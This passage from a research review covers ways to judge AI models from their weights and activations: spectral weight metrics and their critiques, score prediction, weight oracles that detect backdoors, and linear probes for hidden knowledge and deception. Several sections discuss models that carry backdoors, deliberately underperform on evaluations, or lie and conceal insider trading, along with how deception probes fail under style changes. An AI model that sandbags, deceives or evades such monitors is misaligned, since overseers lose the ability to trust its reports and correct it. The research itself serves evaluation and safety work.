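F = constant + ½ log(arithmetic mean of eigenvalues / geometric mean of eigenvalues).

For eigenvalues of 1 and 9, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the geometric mean is 3, so the second term is ½ log(5/3), or about 0.26. The term reaches its minimum of 0 when the two eigenvalues are equal. A perfectly even spectrum is about as far from heavy-tailed as possible, so the formula doesn't straightforwardly imply that heavier tails are better. Wilson and colleagues regard the even case as trivial and derive more complicated behaviour elsewhere, with an additional assumption about the shape of trained spectra.

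### Changing the metric without changing the network

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, argue against the whole family of metrics by finding networks that behave alike but get very different scores. Their simplest example needs no experiment. It has two layers separated by a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying every weight in the first layer by 10 and dividing every weight in the second by 10 doesn't change the output, because the ReLU preserves the factor of 10 and the second layer cancels it.

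For example, a network with one weight per layer might have weights of 2 and 0.5, so an input of 3 gives an output of 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives weights of 20 and 0.05, and the output is still 3 × 20 × 0.05 = 3. But the sum of the squared weights has risen from 4.25 to just over 400. A bigger factor can make such a norm arbitrarily large without changing the network's outputs.

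Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging over the layers doesn't help, which is true of raw norms. But Martin and colleagues averaged the logarithms of norms, and in this example the changes in those logarithms cancel, since log 10 + log 1/10 = 0. The weighted α usually does change. The rescaling multiplies the first layer's largest eigenvalue by 100 and divides the second layer's by 100. If α is 2 in the first layer and 4 in the second, the sum of α × log₁₀ λ_max changes by 2 × 2 − 4 × 2 = −4, so the average over the two layers falls by 2. The average would stay the same only if both layers had the same α.

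The argument doesn't apply to plain α, because multiplying all of a layer's eigenvalues by 100 moves the histogram along the axis but leaves the slope of its tail unchanged. To test α, Mason-Williams and colleagues use other researchers' finding that some layers of a trained network hardly matter. One can reset such a layer to the values it had before training, or sometimes even replace it with fresh random numbers, and the network performs nearly as well.

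Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks' average accuracy was 96.8%, and each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8, well within the good range of 2 to 6. Resetting any one of the third, fourth and fifth layers to its starting weights lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, and the altered networks gave the same answer as the originals on about 96% to 97% of test images. Yet the reset layer's α was often far outside the good range. When the researchers replaced a layer's weights with new random numbers instead, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, but in a fair number of these networks the randomised layer had an α of around 5.

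They repeated the randomisation, ten times per layer, on four larger public models.

| Model | Parameters | Average α before | Rank correlation of α with performance after randomising a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (images) | 21.8 million | 3.38 | 0.006 |
| Vision transformer (images) | 86.6 million | 4.29 | −0.036 |
| GPT-2 (text) | 127 million | 3.87 | −0.038 |
| GPT-2 Large (text) | 774 million | 4.01 | −0.134 |

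In ResNet34, many randomised layers had an α in the good range even though the network did little better than guessing. In the vision transformer, many layers had an α far outside that range, but the network kept almost all of its accuracy.

In the good networks with bad α, the metric was arguably right about many of the layers. These layers still had their starting weights, so an α outside the range correctly marked them as untrained, and the network didn't need them. This doesn't explain the bad networks with good α, where a layer of random numbers looked well trained.

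Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks while holding the spectrum of every layer fixed. The networks reached about the same accuracy whether α was held at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, with roughly 90% for the highest range, though all did worse than networks trained without the constraint. So a network can learn the task with an α that is terrible according to the theory. In another experiment, a network's α after training depended partly on its α before training, and the usual way of choosing starting weights led to final values between 2 and 6. The good range may therefore partly reflect how engineers usually choose starting weights.

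The abstract's claim that these metrics are "unrelated to performance or training" goes further than the results do. In the experiment on starting weights, networks that began with α between 1 and 3 failed to learn the task and kept roughly the same α throughout, and the theory does associate values below 2 with trouble. The results also don't refute the correlations that Martin, Yang and their colleagues found, which concern models that people trained in the ordinary way and didn't manipulate. α might track quality among such models because careful training may produce both, even if α is neither necessary nor sufficient for quality. An evaluator could use α as a rough check for botched training, but only if they trust the supplier, because it is easy to change α without changing the model's behaviour.

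### Whether the critique reaches the free-energy score

Mason-Williams and colleagues did not test Wilson's score. Their rescaling example doesn't change the score when λ minimises F, because multiplying all the final layer's eigenvalues by 100 multiplies both their arithmetic and geometric means by 100, so the ratio of the means stays the same.

The score does change if each feature is rescaled by a different factor, rather than the whole layer by one factor. Suppose the final layer has two features and two outputs, and passes each feature straight to its own output. Both eigenvalues are 1, and the ratio of the means is 1. Dividing the weights that compute the first feature by 3 and multiplying the weights that read it by 3 leaves the network's answers unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 9 and 1, and the score rises by about 0.26. In larger layers, uneven factors also change the shape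 of the spectrum, so they can alter α.

Randomising layers is even more damaging, because F depends only on the final layer. If someone fills the first layer of a good classifier with random numbers, accuracy can collapse, as it did in the 100 digit networks, while F doesn't change. Wilson and colleagues' answer to both objections is that these networks violate their assumptions. Their formula requires a final layer that training has fitted to the features, which is no longer true after such tampering. This is a fair defence of the mathematics. But an evaluator would want the score when she has only the weights, and then she can't check whether the final layer fits the training data.

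All these difficulties arise because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Running the network on a few inputs avoids the problem, since networks that compute the same function give the same outputs. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove how many inputs are enough to identify a function within a known family of networks. (The "probes" are these inputs, not linear probes.) For networks built from smooth functions with q adjustable numbers, almost any 2q + 1 inputs suffice, or about 14 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. An evaluator who also records the activations of every hidden layer needs far fewer. For a typical fully connected network with suitable smooth functions and at most 512 units in any layer, 513 inputs are enough. For networks with ReLUs, no finite number of inputs can identify the function exactly, because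 two networks can agree on every tested input and still differ in a narrow region between those inputs. Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for these networks. If two of them agree on enough random inputs, they probably agree closely on average, though one could still contain a backdoor that the other lacks.

### Predicting scores from other scores

If the only aim is to estimate how good a model is, using its benchmark scores is much easier. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, without access to the model. Its dataset has 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, or 23.3% of the possible combinations, and two numbers per model account for most of the differences in those scores.

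Their method converts each percentage score into log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and then fits two numbers to every model and two to every benchmark. Leaving out some details, a predicted score is

log-odds = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂,

where the a's belong to the model and the b's to the benchmark. A model with a = (2, −1) on a benchmark with b = (0.8, 0.5) gets log-odds of 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, which corresponds to a score of 75%. Known scores determine the numbers, and the numbers fill in the missing scores.

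When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them, half of their predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. When they used scores from five well-chosen benchmarks to predict the rest, the median error was 3.93 points. The five benchmarks covered graduate-level science, a broad expert exam, competitive programming, general knowledge and visual puzzles. In a more realistic test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only data from before each release, plus five scores for the new model. The median error was 4.83 points.

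Different test software can shift the same model's score by more than 5 points, and repeated runs can shift it by 1 to 3, so the predictions are about as accurate as one could hope for from public data. No weight metric discussed here estimates a frontier model's score in percentage points. Wilson's score at best puts a family of models roughly in order. The studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but an evaluator who can run five benchmarks would learn little more about general quality from the spectrum.

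Predicting a model's score from its other scores misses its unusual strengths and weaknesses. The method also assumes that the reported scores reflect what the model can do. If a model deliberately underperformed on all five benchmarks, the predictions would be too low as well. They wouldn't reveal a backdoor either.

### Looking for specific faults in the weights

An evaluator can examine a network's weights for hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it, which is an advantage over tests and activations. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the weights of much smaller transformers. They converted each row of a weight matrix into a vector of the size the language model works with, added a label for the matrix it came from, and appended a question, such as whether the network has dead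 neurons.

Kabra and colleagues first tested whether a language model can use weights at all by asking it to predict a small network's output. Its accuracy initially stalled at 45% when it simulated one block of the network. The cause was a shortcut, since a classifier that ignored the block's weights would score 45.1%. They then split the calculation into five steps, with ordinary code handling the parts in between, and accuracy on unfamiliar networks rose to 99%.

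For the detection task, they trained the oracle on about 4,400 networks with ten kinds of harmless fault and no backdoors, then tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. Its AUROC was 0.93 on the type of backdoor that leaves the clearest trace in the attention weights, and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. They also compared it with a hand-designed detector based on the attention weights. The AUROC for each type in the mixture was as follows:

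| Backdoor | Hand-built detector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, but trained to evade the hand-built detectors | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in last position, largely bypassing attention | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Weak version that only partly works | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The hand-built detector is slightly better on the attack it suits but no better than chance on the last two. In the mixture, the oracle beats chance on every attack, though it is never excellent, which makes it preferable for someone who doesn't know what an attacker did. It detects statistical oddities that tend to accompany backdoors, without identifying what the backdoor does. One sign of this is that starting from the version that had learned to simulate networks lowered the detection AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73.

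False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. To catch 94% of the clearest backdoors, the oracle must also flag 20% of clean networks. If 1 in 100 networks on a model-sharing site had such a backdoor, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. The networks also had only about 2,000 parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model is more than 3 million times larger. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in all the weights would take too much computation for networks with more than a few million parameters. Even a version that scaled up could not give a guarantee, because there are theoretical limits on finding backdoors.

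General-purpose AI agents can now do some of this reading without special training. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gives agents 42 tasks that involve reading or editing the weights of networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion parameters. In ten of the tasks, the agent must diagnose a network without running it, for instance by identifying which environment a small control program was trained for or what further training taught a model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 on these ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. Marasini and colleagues conclude that agents can already read small networks, but no agent came close to the best available repair when asked to fix a language model.

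Five other tasks bear more directly on capabilities. In these, the agent must decide whether a model has a skill hidden by a fault, such as mathematical ability hidden by a tendency to repeat itself, or never learned what the task requires. A small edit to the weights can bring out a hidden skill, but it won't help if the model never learned it. The three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. These figures come from one or two attempts per task, and they may be too low because runs that the benchmark's automatic checks flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them. But on this evidence, even agents that read small networks well can't reliably tell from the weights whether a model lacks a skill or has it and fails to show it.

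## Probing for knowledge a model has but does not express

Researchers have made more progress finding unexpressed abilities from activations than from weights, because they can train a probe on cases where they already know the answer. Several groups report that a probe can pick out the right answer from a model's activations when the model gives a wrong one, and they conclude that models contain knowledge they do not express. If so, ordinary tests underestimate what a model could do for someone who knew how to draw out that knowledge.

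### Ranking answers the model doesn't give

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions from ten datasets. They trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict whether each reply was correct. The probes worked best at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a reply beginning "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at the answer reached an AUROC of 0.85, and one at the end of the reply reached 0.71. A score based on the model's output probabilities for the answer words reached 0.75.

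They then had Mistral answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This improved accuracy on all three tasks tested. The gain was small on trivia questions that the model usually got right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where it was usually wrong or had no settled answer.

A probe like this may detect uncertainty rather than knowledge, since activations can show that a model is guessing without containing the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how well a scoring rule ranks the possible answers to one question. For a question q and a scoring rule S,

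K = share of pairs (a, b) for which S(q, a) > S(q, b),

where a is a correct answer and b a plausible incorrect one. An external rule may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal rule may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal rule gives a clearly higher average K than every external rule.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external rules: the probability that the model would generate the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal rule was a linear probe on the activations for a question and a candidate answer, trained on about 2,000 other questions. Here are the scores from Gemma 2 9B for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine.

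| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and the probe ranks all eight properly. It gives "Volvo" a score of only 0.080, but this doesn't lower K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

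Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models and added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. The probe's K was higher than that of the best external rule for every model and type of question. The average relative difference was 40%, which would mean an internal K of 0.7 if the external K were 0.5. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

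The 40% gap depends on which rules were compared. The probe was trained on labelled examples of the same four kinds of question, whereas the external rules had no training. The gap would shrink with a better external rule and widen with a better probe.

Much of this knowledge is also hard to use. When the probe chose from each model's 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when the researchers added correct answers missing from the samples, which requires already knowing them. The probe can therefore often use a model's activations to identify a correct answer that the model doesn't generate in 1,000 samples.

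*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks whether facts appeared in a model's training data, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. For rare facts in that data, it reports 84% for a probe and 54% for the models' own answers, with a smaller gap in larger models. But the 84% is an average probe score, not the share of questions answered correctly, so the 30-point difference doesn't measure how much knowledge the models have but don't express.

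### A model that answers YES to everything

A much simpler fault can make a model appear to lack knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic questions to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each question listed premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked the model to answer only YES or NO on whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually from affirming something to denying it or the reverse.

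The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that a program had generated using fixed rules.

The questions used 30 patterns of proof, each written out in 20 subject areas. Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every pattern. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap between the conclusion and the premises. It still reached 0.897 on 73 invalid conclusions that used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones.

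The probe on activations from the full question scored 0.964, but some of that doesn't reflect logic, because an invalid conclusion can sound implausible without the premises. A probe on activations from the conclusion alone scored 0.817. When the invalid conclusion kept the same words but swapped who did what to whom, the conclusion-only probe fell to 0.592, while the full-question probe scored 0.915. The activations therefore contain information about whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

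Most of this information also reaches the model's output scores. The logit margin is

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO),

and a model that must pick one of the two words answers YES whenever m is above zero. With no training at all, ranking the conclusions by m gave an AUROC of 0.887. The margin is a weighted sum of the model's final activations, so the last step of the model works like a linear probe with a cut-off of zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, the weights in that sum are fairly good, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. All 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

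The repair is to answer YES only when the margin m exceeds a cut-off τ. Villuri and colleagues chose τ using 29 proof patterns and tested it on the remaining one. The chosen values of τ were about 2.93. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5. The original model answers YES to both, but with the new cut-off it answers YES only to the valid one. The change raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.887 allows an accuracy of about 80%, so the correction achieves nearly all the accuracy the margin allows.

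The cut-off can be set without labelled examples. Placing it at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0% accuracy. But the right cut-off depends on the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues reused a cut-off with a different wording whose margins were centred about two standard deviations away, accuracy was only 63% to 75%.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt has nearly the same effect. On 1,120 questions, the examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%. The margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, and the margins with and without examples had a rank correlation of 0.79. The examples mostly moved the margins so that zero became a sensible cut-off. If they had mainly taught the model logic, it should have become much better at ranking the conclusions.

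Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families. Across 90 such combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions, already had margins centred 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so training on human preferences didn't create the bias towards YES.

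Larger Qwen3 models had less trouble with the cut-off.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy using the corrected margin | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model scores worse than the 4-billion-parameter model on free answers because 113 of its 1,200 replies contain neither YES nor NO. Its margin ranks the conclusions at least as well as the smaller model's does, so its lower accuracy does not by itself show that it is worse at logic.

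### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the logit margin with a probe can help to explain why.

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUROC | High AUROC | A new cut-off or worked examples |
| Concealed | AUROC near 0.5 | High AUROC | Access to the internals |
| Absent | Low AUROC | Low AUROC | Nothing, according to Villuri and colleagues |

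Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers are mainly miscalibrated. To check that their method can also find nothing, Villuri and colleagues built a maze task in which an ant starts at the origin and makes moves such as three units left and two units up. The model must classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

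The model again answered YES to everything. For paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704, which suggests that the model worked out some of the endpoints. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, even though the probe had 1,600 examples. Knowledge of these longer paths' endpoints therefore counts as absent, and the low score shows that the probe doesn't score high on every task.

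"Absent" here means that a linear probe finds little in the activations before the model answers. The model might still solve the maze if it wrote out each move, because that would let it do more computation. On the logic questions, giving Qwen3-0.6B up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy to 90.2%, which is higher than any cut-off on the original margin could achieve and about equal to the probe's 89.8%.

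Concealment is harder to find in these experiments. On the logic questions, the probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for the largest. The short maze paths came closer to showing concealment, with an advantage of 0.118, but the probe was only moderately accurate on them. From the logic results, Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

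That conclusion doesn't apply to the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their K compares the scores of candidate answers to the same question, so raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change it. A misplaced cut-off therefore can't explain why their probe ranks answers better than P(True) does. Either the factual questions involve more concealment than the logic questions, or training gave the probe an advantage that P(True) lacked. Villuri and colleagues didn't test the factual questions, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

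Some failures fit none of the three diagnoses. When the prompt asked for arbitrary letters instead of meaningful words, the AUROC of the 4-billion-parameter model's margin fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. An AUROC of 0.03 is as informative as 0.97, since reversing every answer would make nearly all the rankings right. The model had separated valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letter to each, so moving the cut-off would not correct its answers.

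### When the answer's appearance gives it away

A one-word answer gives a classifier almost no visible features to use. In most earlier probing studies, the model wrote a longer answer, whose length or format might indicate whether it was right. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write logical conclusions themselves, probes seemed to predict which were correct, but a classifier using only ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, did as well or better.

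The result depended on how the answers were graded. With labels based on matching keywords, the ten features reached an AUROC of 0.870 on unfamiliar material and the probe reached 0.856. Two strong language models then judged the answers more carefully, and the share counted as fully correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these stricter labels, the ten features reached 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model and the probe reached 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, errors that are visible in the text.

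The keyword labels also partly measured the answer's length and wording, so a probe could learn to predict the labels from activations that carried this information. Testing on new topics wouldn't expose the problem, because the labels would have the same fault there. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks wouldn't expose it either, because they check whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels.

Villuri and colleagues ran this comparison on their own logic material. Visible features would probably help less with the trivia questions Orgad and colleagues used, because "Hartford" and "New Haven" are both complete, well-formed answers. Without the comparison, a study still can't show how much of its probe's success depends on internal access.

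### Predicting success from the question

Researchers can avoid clues in the answer by reading the activations before the model writes anything. Di Cicco (2026) did this for Qwen3-4B-Instruct in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, using 444 programming tasks, about 40% of which the model solved at the first attempt. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that was linearly predictable from prompt length, the probe still reached 0.842.

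So the probe detects more than length, but it might detect which words appear in the task. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with classifiers that use TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often it uses each word and how rare that word is elsewhere. On programming tasks from the same benchmark, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91 and the word-based classifier reached 0.86. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the word-based classifier did slightly better than the probe. Much of the information about whether a model will succeed is therefore in the wording of the question.

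Lugoloobi and colleagues had student and model results on the same competition math problems. Probes of a model's activations predicted how hard a problem was for students (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). The two kinds of difficulty differ, and probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the student scores did.

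These predictions became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. On other mathematics problems, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations still held some information that the linear probe missed. The linear probe's decline may be partly because the outcome depends on reasoning the model hasn't done yet.

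Probes of this kind also transfer unevenly between subjects. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of six models to predict whether the model would answer trivia questions correctly, then tested the probes on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on question embeddings, which are vectors a separate model computes from the text. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

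| Test questions | Probe | Question-text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. The probe had the advantage when the subject changed, which is better evidence than a high trivia score that it measures something about the model. The probe transferred to sums such as 5 plus 2 but was close to useless on multi-step word problems, and training it on more trivia didn't help with those.

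Probes trained on the word problems did reasonably well, so the model's activations on those problems do contain relevant information, but in a different direction from the one the trivia probe uses. Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern for probes applied to completed answers. These probes transferred between some tasks that require similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall, but elsewhere they rarely did better than the model's output probabilities alone. An evaluator who has tested a correctness probe only on general knowledge can't assume that it works for chemistry or hacking.

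A probe trained on whether a model answered correctly is a poor tool for finding skills the model doesn't show, because it learns to predict performance under the particular settings in which the labels were collected. If the model deliberately underperformed during collection, the probe would learn to predict the underperformance.

### From a probe to a usable capability

If a probe does no better than a classifier given only the text, its success may show only that a classifier can solve the task. For example, the probe given conclusions without their premises still reached 0.933 on negated conclusions, so it can't have been detecting whether they followed from the premises.

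The 81% that Qwen3-0.6B reached with a new cut-off is much stronger evidence of a capability. The cut-off is a single number and can't contain the rules for judging hundreds of logical arguments, so the ability to tell them apart must come almost entirely from the model. An evaluator could also have found this ability without access to the internals, by adding four worked examples to the prompt or letting the model reason. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model only needs to succeed reliably under some conditions when it tries, and Qwen3-0.6B does so with an ordinary four-example prompt if 82% counts as reliable.

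In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven small models transcripts of AI agents failing at tasks and asked which step caused the failure. On transcripts averaging nine steps, Qwen 2.5 7B found the right step 14.3% of the time with the best of three prompting methods, while a probe on its activations found it 47.6% of the time.

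Zheng and colleagues then tried to make the model itself give better answers. Transformers contain attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens. Using labelled transcripts, the researchers picked up to five heads that tended to attend to the faulty step, and up to five others that strongly influenced the model's answer. On a new transcript, their method uses the first group to choose a step, then adjusts the second group to favour that step. The method needs no label for the new transcript, and it raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy to 30.2%. It beat the best prompting method at finding the exact step for all seven models, on both short and long transcripts.

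The improvement shows that someone with access to the model's weights can use some of the information the probe found to produce better answers. It doesn't show that the unmodified model uses that information to find faults, since the researchers built the connection from one group of heads to the other. The improvement could also come from a shortcut: if failures usually occur near the start of a transcript, heads that always attend to early steps would often vote correctly. Testing a classifier that uses only the position of each step would show how much this matters. The scores are also imprecise, since they imply test sets of only 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones.

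Whether a capability like this counts as usable depends on who might use it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify its attention heads, but people who use the model through a company's website cannot. Gekhman's probe identified some facts that the models never produced in 1,000 attempts. To recover such facts with this method, a user needs both full access to the model and a list of candidate answers that includes the right one.

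## Probing for deception and character traits

A model can give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one or because it is lying, and a probe trained to predict correctness doesn't distinguish between the two. To detect lies, researchers therefore train probes on examples of deception. Others look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to broader traits, such as flattery or malice. Each of these measurements comes from one conversation, so it doesn't by itself show an evaluator how the model is disposed to behave across many.

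### Honest and dishonest instructions

Much recent work builds on a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers take a simple statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, and insert it as the model's reply to two prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They record the activations during the reply and fit a linear probe to predict which prompt came before it. They leave out the last five tokens, which reduces the example to "The blue whale is the", so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true.

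The reply is the same in both cases, so only the prompt's effect on the activations can distinguish them. The hope is that this effect is an intention to deceive, which would also be present when a model lies without being told to. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on quite different lies, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. It reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 but sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

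A probe with a high AUROC can still detect deception poorly when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements on transcripts of Google's Gemini working as an agent and reported an AUROC of 0.979. With the cut-off set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal activations and could detect only what a reader might infer from the text.

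Natarajan and colleagues tried the standard instruction pair on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, using ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. They also trained 16 specialised probes, each with prompts that described one kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives AUROCs for five of the ten sets.

| Test set | Standard probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
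| Game that requires convincing someone of a lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

MASK is a benchmark that pressures a model to lie and separately asks it what it believes. The standard probe averaged 0.689 over all ten sets, and the best specialised probes averaged 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results on that set. However, when they picked a probe using half of a set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

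Natarajan and colleagues focused on prompts because of an earlier experiment in which they trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. Such a probe therefore largely measures resemblance to whatever its two training prompts evoked in the model. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and it truthfully admitted that Boeing had known about a software fault. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with prompts about overt lies did not.

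The activations themselves contained enough information. Probes trained on examples from the same test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, although some of that performance may come from peculiarities of each set.

### Other styles, other lies, larger models

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) investigated why these probes fail, using four models from Google's Gemma 3 family. The main training data came from 1,000 factual questions, each asked once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to answer falsely. Kumar then tested the probes on replies in eight other styles, such as pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose.

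| Model | AUROC, plain style | Average over eight other styles | Plain style, first component only | Plain style, first five components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.609 | 0.908 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.661 | 0.981 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.804 | 0.938 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.672 | 0.990 |

The probe for the largest model was perfect in the plain style but useless in the others. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more closely, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the 27B probe averaged 0.983 on the four left out of training.

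Narrow training data, which Kumar concludes caused the collapse, is probably only part of the reason. The later experiment also read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe trained only on plain replies averaged about 0.92 over the eight styles. Most of the recovery in the 27B model therefore came with the change of layer. Adding styles to the training data raised the score on unseen styles from 0.921 to 0.983. Kumar chose the new layer during the experiment with added styles, so finding it may have required styled examples too.

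The last two columns of the table concern how a model encodes deception. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and the low scores in the fourth column show only that this direction isn't the one that separates lies from honest answers. Kumar takes these scores as decisive evidence that deception doesn't lie along a single direction. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, since its output is w·h + b, and it scores at least 0.998 in plain style.

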